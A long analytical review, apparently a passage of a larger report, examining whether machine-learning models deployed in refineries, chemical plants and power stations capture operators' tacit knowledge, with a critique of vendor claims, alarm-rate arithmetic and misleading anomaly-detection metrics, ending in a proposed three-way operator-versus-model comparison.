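The model was right for 99.5 per cent of entries, but it caught only two of the 41 repeats and raised two false alerts. A model that never predicted a repeat would have had the same accuracy. When the team lowered the alert threshold from a probability of 0.5 to 0.012, the model flagged 110 entries and caught about 37 of the 41 repeats, so roughly one alert in three was correct.

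That looks much more useful, but Tamascelli and colleagues chose the new threshold after seeing the test results. The one-in-three figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often acknowledged alarms come back anyway. Only acknowledgements can count as targets, and the team does not report how many of the 8,824 entries were acknowledgements.

A repeated alarm is also weak evidence that the operator's response failed. The operator may have acted correctly on a process that takes an hour to recover, or the alarm may have been chattering. The team does not list removing chatter among its preparation steps. The model could help an operator decide which alarms to watch during an upset, but it predicts only after an alarm has sounded.

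### Event logs from an accelerator

The control system at the Advanced Light Source has more than 200,000 signals, and an event log records changes of state in thousands of them, whether or not an alarm sounds. An entry might show that a motor has finished moving or that a power supply has switched off.

Sulc and colleagues treat this log as if it were text. They split each signal's name into parts, such as the section of the machine and the device. A language-processing method called Word2Vec then gives each part a list of numbers, so that parts which appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Adding up the lists for all the parts gives one list for the whole entry. A neural network reads the entries in order and turns each recent sequence x into a point f(x). During training on normal operation, it learns to place these points close to a fixed centre c. The anomaly score is the distance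 from that centre:

s = ‖f(x) − c‖.

In one of two faults the team describes from 2025, the accelerator lost its electron beam on 25 June. For more than a minute beforehand, the model scored routine log entries between 0.012 and 0.024. At 11:33:01 it scored three entries from one part of the ring at 1.52, 1.07 and 1.19, and operators later traced the fault to that part. The model had found the right place in a long log, but the three entries came from interlocks, the automatic systems that protect the machine, so it probably found the fault no sooner than they did.

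The second case, a partial loss of the beam on 11 April, comes closer to an early warning. A power supply in another part of the ring changed state at 06:36:05, almost two and a half minutes before the loss, and scored 0.15 against a usual 0.04. The operators also noted in their logbook that the device had tripped. But the account doesn't show that it caused the loss, and the operators named a different power supply as the only alarm. That one scored 0.17, just after the beam-loss signal had scored 0.39, so anyone who checked the highest score first would have found the effect before the suspected cause.

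Sulc and colleagues do not report how many entries the model learned from, or how often it gave a score of 0.15 on an ordinary day. The two faults show that the method can help diagnose a fault after it happens, but they provide little evidence of its value as a warning.

### The hours before the first alarm

A model trained only on alarms could not learn from the early scaling of the heating coil, or from the blocked strainer that the operator caught in time, because the alarm log would have no entry for either.

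On the morning of the Toledo accident, an operator noticed a cue that an alarm log cannot record. A pressure-relief valve was opening and closing rapidly and shaking the pipework. He radioed from the unit that he didn't know how much longer the pipe could take it, because it was "getting beat up really bad", and asked for permission to isolate the valve. About 25 minutes later, a small connection broke off the pipe. The investigators could quote his warning because they had the radio traffic.

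A log that includes changes of state can sometimes capture an earlier cue. Suppose a compressor starts whenever the pressure in a plant's compressed-air system gets low, normally once an hour. If a leak develops, the compressor may start every 50 minutes, then every 40, while the pressure stays within its alarm limits. A field operator might notice that the compressor seems to be starting more often, and the event log would record the time of every start. But the model has to use those times. The accelerator team built its inputs from the names and descriptions of the signals, so a similar model might detect only that compressor entries had become more common.

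### Fewer alarms and earlier detection

Engineers can fix most alarm problems without a model that learns. They can count which alarms sound most often, ask whether an operator needs to do anything about each one, and then change or remove it. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with the "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. It also suggests replaying the past month or year of alarms to see what a proposed change would have done.

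Emerson (2026), a maker of control systems, describes such a review at Petromidia, Romania's largest refinery. Operators routinely faced alarm floods, and some alarms stayed on permanently during normal operation. Engineers used Emerson's software to find the worst alarms and checked changes to limits, priorities and suppression rules against plant data. Emerson says alarms fell from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000.

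Two million alarms a month is about 46 a minute across the refinery. Even at 50,000 a month, about twelve consoles would have to share the alarms equally to meet the target of one per console every ten minutes. Emerson reports that alarm rates are now within the EEMUA guideline but doesn't give the number of consoles. Even if the figures are rounded in the vendor's favour, the reduction is a far larger practical gain than either learned model has shown.

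The refinery also used to keep its alarm history for only four or five days and now keeps it for nearly two months. That is long enough to find a chattering alarm but far too short for a model to learn to recognise an upset last seen three years ago. Plants need to archive rare floods separately if a model is to learn from them.

Reducing nuisance alarms can increase a detector's lead time without the detector finding faults any earlier. Suppose the temperature in the heated tank is falling by half a degree an hour, and a detector raises an alert two hours before the low alarm at 75 °C. If engineers lower the limit to 72 °C to prevent nuisance alarms, the alarm will sound six hours later, and the detector's lead time will grow from two hours to eight although its alert comes at the same time. Too many alarms can make the detector look late instead. At 46 alarms a minute, some alarm will almost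 always have sounded just before the detector's alert, so a tester has to decide in advance which alarms count for each fault.

Emerson reports only alarm counts, not how early anyone noticed a fault. Operators with fewer alarms to answer may well spend more time looking at trends and so notice drifts sooner. Rompetrol, which runs Petromidia, says its operators can now focus on meaningful alarms.

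Sometimes the best improvement is a new alarm. The Toledo drum had two working level gauges. One inferred the level from the liquid's pressure, but engineers had calibrated it for a heavier liquid than naphtha, so it levelled off at about 67 per cent of its range while the radar gauge showed the top of the range. After the accident, the refinery added an alarm that sounds when the gauges differ by more than 10 per cent, a strong sign that the drum contains hydrocarbons. A detector that compares sensors, like the one for the two flow meters, could in principle have caught this disagreement. But a model trained on the refinery's historian could not have learned to do this, because the historian had not recorded the radar readings.

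## Systems installed in working plants

Models trained on plant data or simulations now run in refineries, chemical plants and power stations in the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Japan. The best documented one controls two valves on a distillation column and learned to do so on a simulator. Evidence that models can give early warning is much more limited. The most detailed account is of one unit at a Texas refinery, where a model forecast five drops in steam pressure an average of 12 minutes ahead.

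Company announcements often group four different tasks under the name AI. On the night of the blocked strainer, an early-warning system would have alerted the operator that the outlet valve was unusually far open. An advice system would have suggested starting the spare pump, and a control system would have started it. An optimisation system looks for settings that make the same product with less energy, so it would not have helped with the strainer. Only early warning directly concerns what operators notice before an alarm, and a company can succeed at the other three tasks without it.

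### Early warning

In a batch plant, a model can compare each batch with earlier ones, because they should all follow much the same course. *Online big data chemical batch analytics*, by Hollender, Chioua and Xu, describes an assistant that ABB researchers developed for such a plant. It learns from past batches how the readings should develop over time, a pattern engineers call a "golden batch". When the current batch departs from that pattern, the assistant warns the operator and identifies the variables involved. A temperature of 60 °C might be normal two hours into a batch but worrying after four, and a fixed alarm limit can't distinguish the two. The researchers validated the assistant in a batch chemical plant and say operators can use it to correct a batch that is still running.

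Other ABB researchers worked on continuous plants in the German research project FEE. *Big Data to Support Operators in Chemical Plants*, by Ouertani and Klöpper, describes how operators browse trend displays during quiet hours, looking for anything suspicious. Inexperienced operators find it hard to judge whether a trend is abnormal. The project's software cuts each signal's history into hour-long episodes and scores the latest hour by its distance from the most similar hours in the archive. A heat map shows the operator the most suspicious signals. For each one, the screen shows the current trend beside a normal hour and a similar hour from the past, and the operator can look up what the shift notes or alarm log recorded at that time.

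This is a sensible way to deal with harmless oddities, because the operator gets both a score and something to compare the signal with. But the software examines one signal at a time, so it would miss the two flow meters that disagreed while each gave an ordinary reading. An hour is also too short to show slow drift. The steam valve on the fouled exchanger opens less than a hundredth of a percentage point further in that time, so at best the software could flag the valve once it reached positions it had rarely held before. The refinery company PCK and the chemical companies BASF and INEOS provided data and feedback for the project, but Ouertani and Klöpper report no results from a live trial.

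At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a steam turbine drives a compressor in the delayed coker. When the steam pressure dips, the compressor can trip, and the refinery then has to burn off gas in its flare. Operators can prevent this by cutting steam to less important equipment, if they have time. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) covers a talk by Frederic Robert, a senior engineer at TotalEnergies, who reported that Honeywell's software had warned of five dips, 12 minutes ahead on average. That met the target of 10 to 15 minutes, though the team now wanted 15 to 25.

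Seven months later Thomas Klein, who works on process control at the refinery, gave an update in Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). He said the warning comes 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and operators have acted on at least two alerts. He also gave an average gain of about 18 minutes, which doesn't fit a range that stops at 18. He said accuracy "increased by 85%", which could mean several things.

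Klein's explanation of how the team improved the model is more informative. The first version gave little warning, so they added the pressure's volatility, its rate of change, its acceleration and its distance from the threshold. Three of these four are the ingredients of a school physics formula. If the pressure is a distance d above its limit, falling at a rate r, and the fall is speeding up by a, it will reach the limit after a time t given by

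d = rt + ½at².

As an invented example, suppose the pressure is 4 bar above the limit and falling by 0.2 bar a minute, and that rate grows by 0.02 bar a minute every minute. The formula gives 12.4 minutes of warning. Honeywell's model may well do better, but neither account compares it with the formula, so the pilot doesn't show that the model learned more than how to extend a trend.

The refinery tried two other predictions. One forecast when the coke drums would fill, with 75 per cent accuracy, but the team dropped it because the timing of a drum switch also depends on conditions the model did not include. Such failures are rarely published, and the inclusion of this one makes the rest of Klein's account more believable.

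The other predicted when the heater tubes would need spalling, which means blasting out the coke with steam. Its accuracy was also about 75 per cent, and it updated its forecast every two hours over a cycle of 28 to 30 days. Klein doesn't define accuracy here. If it means the share of updates that were right, and spalling is due only in the last two days of a 28-day cycle, a model that always predicted "not yet" would be right 93 per cent of the time.

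Honeywell has since made larger claims for Experion Cognition, which it introduced in June 2026 after a proof of concept at the Borouge petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The platform makes recommendations and can also take decisions for the operator. Honeywell (2026) says it will help less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to "that of a seasoned veteran". The only evidence it gives for early warning is a statement that the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents in "multiple pilots". Honeywell doesn't name the pilots or say how many incidents there were.

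Borouge's own figures are forecasts. According to Process Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations*, the results "indicate the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent and cut downtime by 20 per cent. Borouge (2025) also announced a separate proof of concept at the same complex with Honeywell's competitor Yokogawa.

### Monitoring centres for power stations

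Electricity companies have used early-warning software for much longer, but mostly to protect machines. Duke Energy, an American utility, runs a monitoring centre where five people handle the results from software that learns the normal pattern of each machine's readings. Slides by Duke's Augspurger list 237 generating units, more than 11,000 models and more than 500,000 data points, which the software checks every five minutes.

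That makes 144 million checks a day. If only one in a million crossed a threshold for no good reason, the five would get 144 false alerts a day. According to an older set of slides from Duke Energy, the centre's staff screen every alert before they pass anything to a power station, to keep the stations' trust. The centre belongs to maintenance, and its staff avoid committing themselves to problems that would develop in less than 24 hours because, as the slides put it, "We are not an extension of the operators."

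*EPRI, Industry Collaborators Explore the Enormous Potential Value of Data*, an article in the Electric Power Research Institute's magazine, EPRI Journal, describes a case in which the software detected a very small step in the vibration of a recently rebuilt steam turbine. The plant's operators did not see it. The centre's staff were concerned, but thought the machine might be settling in. A month later the vibration stepped up again, and the staff arranged with the operators to stop the turbine, which had been shedding small pieces of its blades.

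Of the accounts of installed systems here, only this one compares an alert with what operators had noticed. The software found something they had missed, which is different from learning what they know. The centre's analysts also did much of the work. According to AVEVA's *Duke Energy Predictive Analytic Success Story*, a page from the software's supplier, the core analysts each have 20 to 30 years in the industry. The alerts that reach a power station reflect their experience as well as the model's training.

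Nuclear plants use the same approach. Duke slides published by AVEVA (2021) show that the centre applies the software to readings from existing sensors on major and critical equipment at Duke's 11 reactors, which are spread over six sites. A U.S. Department of Energy project aims to give nuclear plants owned by several utilities a standard form of remote monitoring. The project also covers operators' rounds, starting with the choice of sensors. Operators see leaks and hear rough pumps on their rounds, so new sensors there could add some of those cues to the records.

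The coker model works minutes ahead, and Duke's centre works days or weeks ahead. The operator became worried about the blocked strainer after a little over two hours, a timescale between the two. Many of the drifts that a crew might catch within a shift probably also fall in that range.

### Advice

Port Arthur also has a system that advises operators after an alarm has sounded. It uses past alarms, the responses to them and the plant's piping diagrams to give the operator examples of what happened before and which response worked best. The refinery set it up for more than 300 coker signals, and its own experts checked and approved the guidance. Klein considers it most valuable for new operators. The Augmented Operator offered similar help at Draugen, but with a less clear check on the advice.

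The experts' approval makes the advice safer, but it also means that the system doesn't depend on the logs alone.

In September 2026, the Texas company ControlRooms launched four AI agents that combine early warning with advice. According to its press release, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (Chemical Online), one agent looks for departures from the normal pattern across thousands of instruments and finds them before conventional alarms sound. Another suggests remedies, using plant documents and chemical engineering knowledge. A third records operators' observations as text or hands-free voice notes, and the fourth drafts the shift handover.

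The voice notes are the most interesting part because they could capture timestamped remarks that the historian leaves out, such as one about a rough-sounding pump. ControlRooms says that every note, alert and resolution improves the agents, and that it is "live at over 30 plants" and has customers saving tens of millions of dollars. It also says the software cuts through false positives, but it gives no rate of false alerts, lead time or count of faults.

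### Optimisation and control

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses its COMPAS system to save energy at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. One of the products is 1-butene, which is hard to separate from similar molecules. Plants like this often make the product purer than the customer requires, as a safety margin, and this uses extra steam. COMPAS calculates how far the plant can reduce the margin under current conditions and recommends settings, and the operator decides whether to use them. Evonik reported in November 2026 that steam use per unit of product had fallen by about 6 per cent.

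The team chose not to rely on the plant's logs to train its AI models for optimisation. According to Evonik, historical data cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, and some states have never occurred. The engineers therefore built a physical simulation, checked it against operating data, and ran more than a million scenarios to train the models.

Yokogawa made a similar choice for control. At a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators of a distillation column had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Changes in the weather kept upsetting the balance, and conventional automation had not been able to maintain it. Collins would probably call this skilled manual work partly somatic.

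Yokogawa's program learned by reinforcement learning, trying valve movements on a simulator and receiving a score for the results. Engineers then compared its behaviour with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). For six months, operators reviewed the recommended settings and manually entered the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). After those six months, the program moved the valves itself, within fixed limits and with the existing alarms and safety systems still active.

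The controller ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or any product below standard, and has now been in routine use for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. That comparison is with the plant's earlier steam use, so changes in feed or production could explain part of the saving. Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 article, but the speaker was a manager at ENEOS Materials, which owns the plant, and a company is unlikely to leave a poor controller running for four years.

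*"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's interview with the plant's staff, reports that operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody stopped it, and the column ran normally. These are among the few recorded cases in which operators' suspicions proved unfounded. The AI took over a job that had depended on experienced judgement without copying that judgement, and staff now say they can learn from watching it.

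The oil company ENEOS and the AI firm Preferred Networks relied more on records. Their system learned from past data how sensor readings varied with valve movements, using simulated data to fill gaps (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant*, 2021). It ran a butadiene unit in Kawasaki for two days, monitoring 25 important factors and adjusting 12 valves. In January 2024 the partners put a crude oil distillation unit with 930 sensors and 13 valves under continuous AI control. ENEOS (2024) says the system is more stable and efficient than manual operation, including when the refinery switches crude oils, but doesn't give figures for the improvement.

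ENEOS keeps control and early warning separate. Its 2024 progress report to a Japanese public–private council on industrial safety (ENEOS, 2024) lists three separate items: AI control of the butadiene unit; a tool for detecting abnormal operation, installed at all its sites; and a tool for detecting early signs of trouble, installed at three. The company evidently still wants other tools to watch for trouble, even though its AI can run a distillation unit.

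### The published evidence compared

In the table, a dash marks a missing figure, which may exist in a company's files or a fuller publication. "n/a" means the column doesn't apply to the task.

| System and main task | Data used | Length of trial or use | Events caught | Lead time | False alerts | Who judged the output | Could operators overrule it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
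| ABB batch assistant: warning | Past batches | – | – | – | – | – | Yes, it only warns |
| FEE display: warning | Hour-long episodes of single signals | – | – | – | – | – | Yes, it only displays |
| Honeywell at Port Arthur, steam: warning | Control-system readings | About a year | 5 by November 2025 | 12 minutes on average | – | –, but operators acted on at least two alerts | Yes, it only warns |
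| Experion Cognition at Borouge: warning, advice and control | – | Trials during 2025 | – | 5–10 minutes, in unnamed pilots | – | – | – |
| ControlRooms: warning and advice | Readings, plant documents, operators' notes | – | – | "Before conventional alarms" | – | – | – |
| Duke Energy centre: warning | Existing sensors, every 5 minutes | Years of routine use | One described above | – | – | The centre's own analysts | Yes, it only warns |
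| Evonik COMPAS: optimisation | Over a million simulations, plus live readings | – | n/a | n/a | n/a | Operators | Yes |
| Yokogawa at Yokkaichi: control | Simulator, checked against plant data | 35 days, then over four years | n/a | n/a | n/a | Engineers and veteran operators | Yes |
| ENEOS and Preferred Networks: control | Past readings and valve movements, plus simulations | 2 days in 2021; crude unit since January 2024 | n/a | n/a | n/a | – | – |

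The false-alert column has the fewest entries. A detector that raised 100 alerts a year at each of 30 plants would give its maker 30 success stories a year even if only 1% of its alerts were correct.

The number of missed events is just as hard to find. At Port Arthur the model forecast five pressure dips, but neither account gives the total number of dips. If there were fifteen, the model missed two-thirds of them. Even if there were only five, catching them all would be weak evidence, since a model that catches only 55 per cent of dips has a one-in-twenty chance of catching five in a row.

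Honeywell (2025) calls the five events "potential events", which leaves some doubt about what they were. An alert that was not followed by a trip may have been unnecessary, as may an early intervention in an audit trail. The engineers could find out by checking whether the steam pressure actually fell, and they may have done so.

A different problem with lead time is where to start measuring it. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell and TotalEnergies pilot AI-assisted control room* says the predictions came 12 minutes before "an alarm incident". An operator who noticed the falling pressure 15 minutes before the alarm would have been three minutes ahead of the model. This is plausible, because Robert said power fluctuations often disturbed the refinery's steam supply, so a call from the boiler house might have reached the coker console first. Klein himself said that experienced operators can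 anticipate alarms from the current state of the process, and presented the alarm guidance as help for those who can't.

### Has any of these systems learned what operators know?

Good evidence would require a record of operators' suspicions as they arose, which the field studies lacked, and of the oddities operators dismissed. A model trained only on the logs would have to raise alerts for the suspicions but not for the dismissed oddities, and do so better than a simple rule, such as the formula for a falling pressure. No such comparison has been published for any of the installations described here.

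The nearest example is the spalling model at Port Arthur, whose outputs, Klein says, "closely matched operator experiences". He adds that meeting operators' expectations is very hard, and he was sceptical of AI beforehand, so the remark deserves some weight. But spalling is a routine job done about once a month, and by November 2025 the team had tested the prediction on a single event. Operators who know the schedule would usually agree with a model that has learned it, even if neither could recognise a heater that was fouling unusually fast.

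The system from ENEOS and Preferred Networks has the most suitable training data, because it learned partly from what operators had done with the valves. Its reported advantage over manual control could come from that experience, or equally from adjusting 13 valves at once without getting tired, which no operator can do.

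## Testing whether a model has the operators' knowledge

The claim that a model "knows what the operators know" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that the model detects a specified kind of drift at least as early as experienced operators do, while staying within a set limit on false alarms. If false alarms weren't limited, a detector that sounded the alarm constantly would pass. The kind of drift has to be specified so that a developer can't use good results on fouled heat exchangers to support a claim about gas leaks.

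A tester needs a record of when operators became suspicious and a fair way to score the model. Several common scoring methods are badly misleading.

### How many alerts are real?

A false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that a detector flags. A detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so Blakely's limit of 0.1 per cent allowed about three false alerts a day. A rate of 1 per cent would produce about 29.

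Three false alerts a day would far outnumber the real ones, because real drifts are rare. Suppose one drift begins each month and the detector catches 80 per cent of them. In 30 days it makes 86,400 decisions and raises about 86 false alerts, against an average of 0.8 real ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 108,000.

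That calculation counts every flagged normal sample as a separate alert, but a sensible display would merge neighbouring ones. Suppose false flags come in runs averaging 12 samples, or six minutes, while a real drift lasts three hours and the detector flags all 360 samples of each drift it catches. The share of alerts that are real then depends heavily on whether the tester counts flagged samples or merged alerts.

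| What the tester counts | Real, per month | False, per month | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One alert per caught drift, but every flagged normal sample | 0.8 | 86 | 0.9% |
| Every flagged sample | 288 | 86 | 77% |
| One alert per unbroken run | 0.8 | 7 | 10% |

The detector is the same in every row. An operator would experience something like the last row, with about two interruptions a week, one in ten of them a real drift. A developer can honestly report the 77 per cent, but a crew that relies on it will be disappointed.

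Many published measures have this problem. *DQE* (2026) compares two detectors whose alerts last equally long in total, but one scatters its false alarms over several occasions. The scattered alarms would cause more needless interventions, yet most measures give both detectors the same score.

If each continuous run counts as one alert, a detector that stays on for a whole month raises only one, so a tester should report both the number of separate alerts and the hours spent in alert.

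The rule for merging alerts has to suit the speed of the drift. In *CARE to Compare*, Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024) use a counter for wind turbines that goes up by one for each ten-minute reading the detector flags and down by one for each it doesn't. An alert sounds when the counter reaches 72, which takes at least 12 hours. That is reasonable for a fault that develops over days, but the operator in the earlier example suspected the strainer after little more than two hours, so this counter would have been too slow to be useful that night. Gück and colleagues advise a lower threshold for shorter events.

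Two detectors with the same false-positive rate can also interrupt a crew at very different rates if one produces scores more often. One of Blakely's neural detectors gives about one score for every 20 samples. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would raise a false alert about once a week, while a detector that scores every sample would raise about three a day.

To compare a model with operators, the tester should set the model's threshold so that it raises false alarms as often as the operators have needless suspicions. If crews have one per twelve-hour shift, or 60 a month, the model should also raise 60 a month. A plant may well want far fewer from a machine, but that is a question of how many the crew will tolerate.

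### Scoring rules that inflate results

Random guessing can score very well on point-adjusted F1, which counts every sample in a fault as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Suppose a detector flags 1 per cent of samples at random, and each fault lasts five hours, or 600 samples. The chance that it flags at least one sample in a given fault is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8 per cent, so it gets credit for almost every abnormal sample in the data.

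In a worked example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises an F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing the detector's output. The adjustment can also hide false alarms. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) gives an example in which detecting one long fault keeps precision as high as 0.8 despite two false alarms. If that were the only fault, counting events would give a precision of one third.

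Researchers have since proposed better measures. Lyu (2026) tested them in *Did We Actually Fix It?* by using them to score random detectors on 250 recordings. He counted how often a random detector reached 90 per cent of the best real detector's score. A single random attempt reached that threshold on at most 11 per cent of the recordings under any of the new measures. But when he kept the best of several attempts, some of the measures failed. One of these was affiliation F1, which gives partial credit for alerts close to a fault. Under this measure, the best of three random attempts reached the threshold on a quarter of the recordings, and the best of 41 did so on 98 per cent.

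Measures based on precision and recall were much more reliable, because a random detector's precision can't rise far above the share of abnormal samples. Lyu recommends these measures and asks researchers to report a single run or say how many they tried. Training ten versions of a model and publishing the best score creates a milder form of the same problem.

A careless split between training and test data can do even more damage. Detectors often use a window of recent readings, such as the last hour. If readings arrive every 30 seconds and a new window starts with each one, neighbouring windows share 119 of their 120 readings. If a tester randomly assigns 80 per cent of the windows to the training set, about 96 per cent of the test windows will have an immediate neighbour there, and the model can score well by memorising it.

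Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, measured the effect on standard datasets of machine wear, including wear in jet engines and bearings. Depending on how they split the data, a model with a real accuracy of about 20 to 60 per cent could appear to reach 99.9 per cent. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) varied the overlap between windows. Starting windows 100 readings apart instead of two lowered precision on a random split by a median of 0.256, although part of that drop came from having fewer windows to train on. The paper treats random-split results only as an upper bound and reports the overlap beside each one.

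Shamim and colleagues avoid the overlap by cutting the record into long chunks and assigning each whole chunk to training or testing before they make any windows. This removes the near-copies, but they assign the chunks at random, so a model tested on the middle of a bearing's life may have trained on the end of it. A model in a control room would have no future data to learn from. To test early warning, the model should therefore be trained on earlier data and tested on later data, with a gap between the two at least as long as the window.

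*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) warns that future data can also leak in when a developer chooses the model's inputs or settings before splitting the data. If the developer used the test faults to help choose 30 of 8,000 signals, the model already depends on some of the data meant to test it.

Labels taken from the alarm log cause the opposite problem, because they penalise early detection. Suppose a blockage starts at midnight, a detector flags it from one o'clock onwards, the alarm sounds at three and the crew clears the blockage at four. If the tester labels the fault as starting when the alarm sounds, two of the detector's three hours count as false, which gives a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5. The ordinary limit alarm gets a perfect 1, so any detector that flags the fault earlier scores lower than the alarm.

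*Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that operators' labels can also come late, because people may mark a fault only once its effects are obvious or at the next inspection round. Gück and colleagues labelled the start of each turbine fault using service reports, operators' feedback and the data. For two of their three wind farms, they think the true start may be earlier than the label but is very unlikely to be later.

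Testers can mark an uncertain period before each fault and leave alerts in that period out of the false-alert count. The period has to be short and fixed in advance, or testers could use it to excuse any false alert. They should also include faults that maintenance staff confirmed but that never set off an alarm, since a good crew often caught those.

### Measuring how early a warning comes

*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) notes that most measures account poorly for detection delay. A common fix is to set a deadline. One score in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) counts a fault as detected only if an alarm comes within five time steps of the fault's start. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), this kind of limit makes high scores much harder to get by random guessing. With a reading every 30 seconds, five steps is two and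 a half minutes, which might suit a tripped pump but is too short to detect fouling that builds up over six weeks.

Gück and colleagues weight each flagged reading by when it occurs in the fault, instead of setting a deadline. A reading counts fully in the first half of the fault, then less and less until it counts for nothing at the end. The earliness score is the weight of the flagged readings divided by the total weight of all readings in the fault. A detector that flags every reading in the first half and none in the second scores two thirds, while one that does the reverse scores one third.

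The earliness measure rewards a detector for keeping its alarm on, although a crew mostly needs the first alert. The halfway point of a fault also leaves an hour to act if the fault lasts two hours, but a week if it lasts two weeks. Earliness is one of four parts of the overall score, along with coverage of faults, recognition of normal running and few false alarm events. An autoencoder scored 0.66 overall, and random guessing scored 0.5.

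Lead time in minutes is easier to interpret, but averaging it can make a better detector look worse. Suppose one detector catches four faults out of ten, each an hour before the alarm. Another catches the same four just as early and the other six ten minutes before the alarm. The second detector's average lead time is 30 minutes, compared with 60 for the first, even though it catches more faults. A better summary is the share of all faults, including missed ones, for which the warning came at least 10, 30 or 60 minutes before the alarm. The plant can then choose the threshold that matches how long its crew needs to act.

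Random alerts can also appear to give early warning. If a detector raises three alerts a day at random, and the tester counts any alert in the 24 hours before an alarm as a warning, the detector will appear to predict 95 per cent of the faults, on average 17 hours ahead. With a two-hour limit, it would still appear to predict 22 per cent. Any claimed lead time should be reported alongside the lead time that random alerts would produce at the same rate.

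### What simulator studies measured

Researchers have often tested operators in simulators, usually to compare screen designs. None of the four studies described here tested a model and operators on the same faults, but together they provide most of what such a test would need.

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) has the best design to copy. Six crews of licensed operators used a simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling-water reactor, identical to the plant where they worked. Each crew went through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the disturbances in three of them. The other three are the relevant ones for tacit knowledge, because no procedure could resolve their unfamiliar disturbances and the operators had to rely on their own understanding of the plant.

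Each scenario ran for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, and the team scored this phase separately. Process experts had listed what a good operator would do. During the run, an expert watched what the operators said and did and awarded up to three points for each item. The crews used three kinds of display, and the team balanced the order so that practice wouldn't favour any display.

One display made a clear difference, and only before the alarm in the unfamiliar scenarios. Its graphics were designed to support problem-solving, while the other displays were based on diagrams of the plant's pipes and equipment. So the same operators can notice more or less depending on how a screen presents the plant, and this could affect the results of any test that shows operators stored trends.

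The study would need changes before it could test early noticing. The points measured the quality of the operators' work, not when they first became suspicious. Every scenario contained a disturbance, so nobody could count how often operators became suspicious without one. Ten minutes is also too short for most drifts.

In *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design*, Vargas (2015) recorded response times and misses for 48 control room operators from the South African energy company Sasol. The operators, who had 13.6 years' experience on average, watched a simulated crude oil unit for about nine minutes at a time and clicked a button whenever a gauge changed state, while looking after a second, unrelated process. Depending on the display, they caught 27 to 35 per cent of the changes before the gauge returned to normal, and took 27 to 38 seconds to respond.

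That is a poor score for experienced people, but the busiest scenarios had 47 changes in nine minutes. The displays showed when a gauge was out of range, so a few lines of code would have caught every change. If a developer used a task like this to compare operators with a model, the model would score higher without having any of the operators' knowledge. A fair test needs faults that no display has already flagged.

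*Shadow operator* (2023) describes a training system for air separation plants. The researchers programmed an automatic controller to start making wrong decisions at set times, and two operators had to notice and take over. Their shortest delay over three tasks was 114 seconds. Because the researchers chose when the trouble began, they could measure the delay exactly, which is seldom possible with plant records. The delay includes the time the operators took to decide and act, so they may have suspected a problem sooner.

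Licensed operators are hard to recruit for studies. In 2017, Idaho National Laboratory compared three versions of a turbine control system with a single crew of three people, having used two crews for a similar study the year before. The laboratory also showed the operators a system that predicts faults, which it covered in a separate report. That work tested an aid for operators, but testing whether a model has their knowledge requires the operators and the model to work separately.

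### A three-way comparison

The comparison below is a proposal that no published study seems to have carried out. It uses the same real drifts three times, with less of the control room available each time.

In the first condition, operators work a normal shift with all their usual sources of information, including the radio, the smell of the plant and talking to each other. They press a button whenever something makes them suspicious. In the second condition, other experienced operators from the same plant, who were off duty at the time, watch a replay of the stored trends and press the same button. In the third, the model processes the same stored data one reading at a time.

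Suppose the plant collects 40 confirmed drifts in this way, and that all three conditions produce the same rate of needless suspicions.

| Condition | Drifts noticed before the cut-off, out of 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Operators with the full control room | 30 |
| Operators with stored trends only | 22 |
| Model | 15 |

The operators caught eight fewer drifts when they had only the stored trends. This suggests that the cues for those drifts never reached the logs, so the remedy would be a new sensor, such as a microphone or a vibration monitor. The model caught seven fewer drifts than the operators did from the same trends. More sensors wouldn't close that gap, but a better model or more training examples might.

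If the model had instead matched the 22, its developers could fairly say that it got as much from the logs as experienced people do, but not that it matched the crew.

The replay has to stop at the crew's first action or the first alarm, whichever comes sooner, because an action such as switching a loop to manual would reveal the operator's suspicion and spoil the comparison. This cut-off favours the crew on shift, since the others lose any time they might have had to notice the fault afterwards. A simulator avoids this problem because the tester can let the fault continue while operators only report what they notice, but it can't reproduce the smell of gas.

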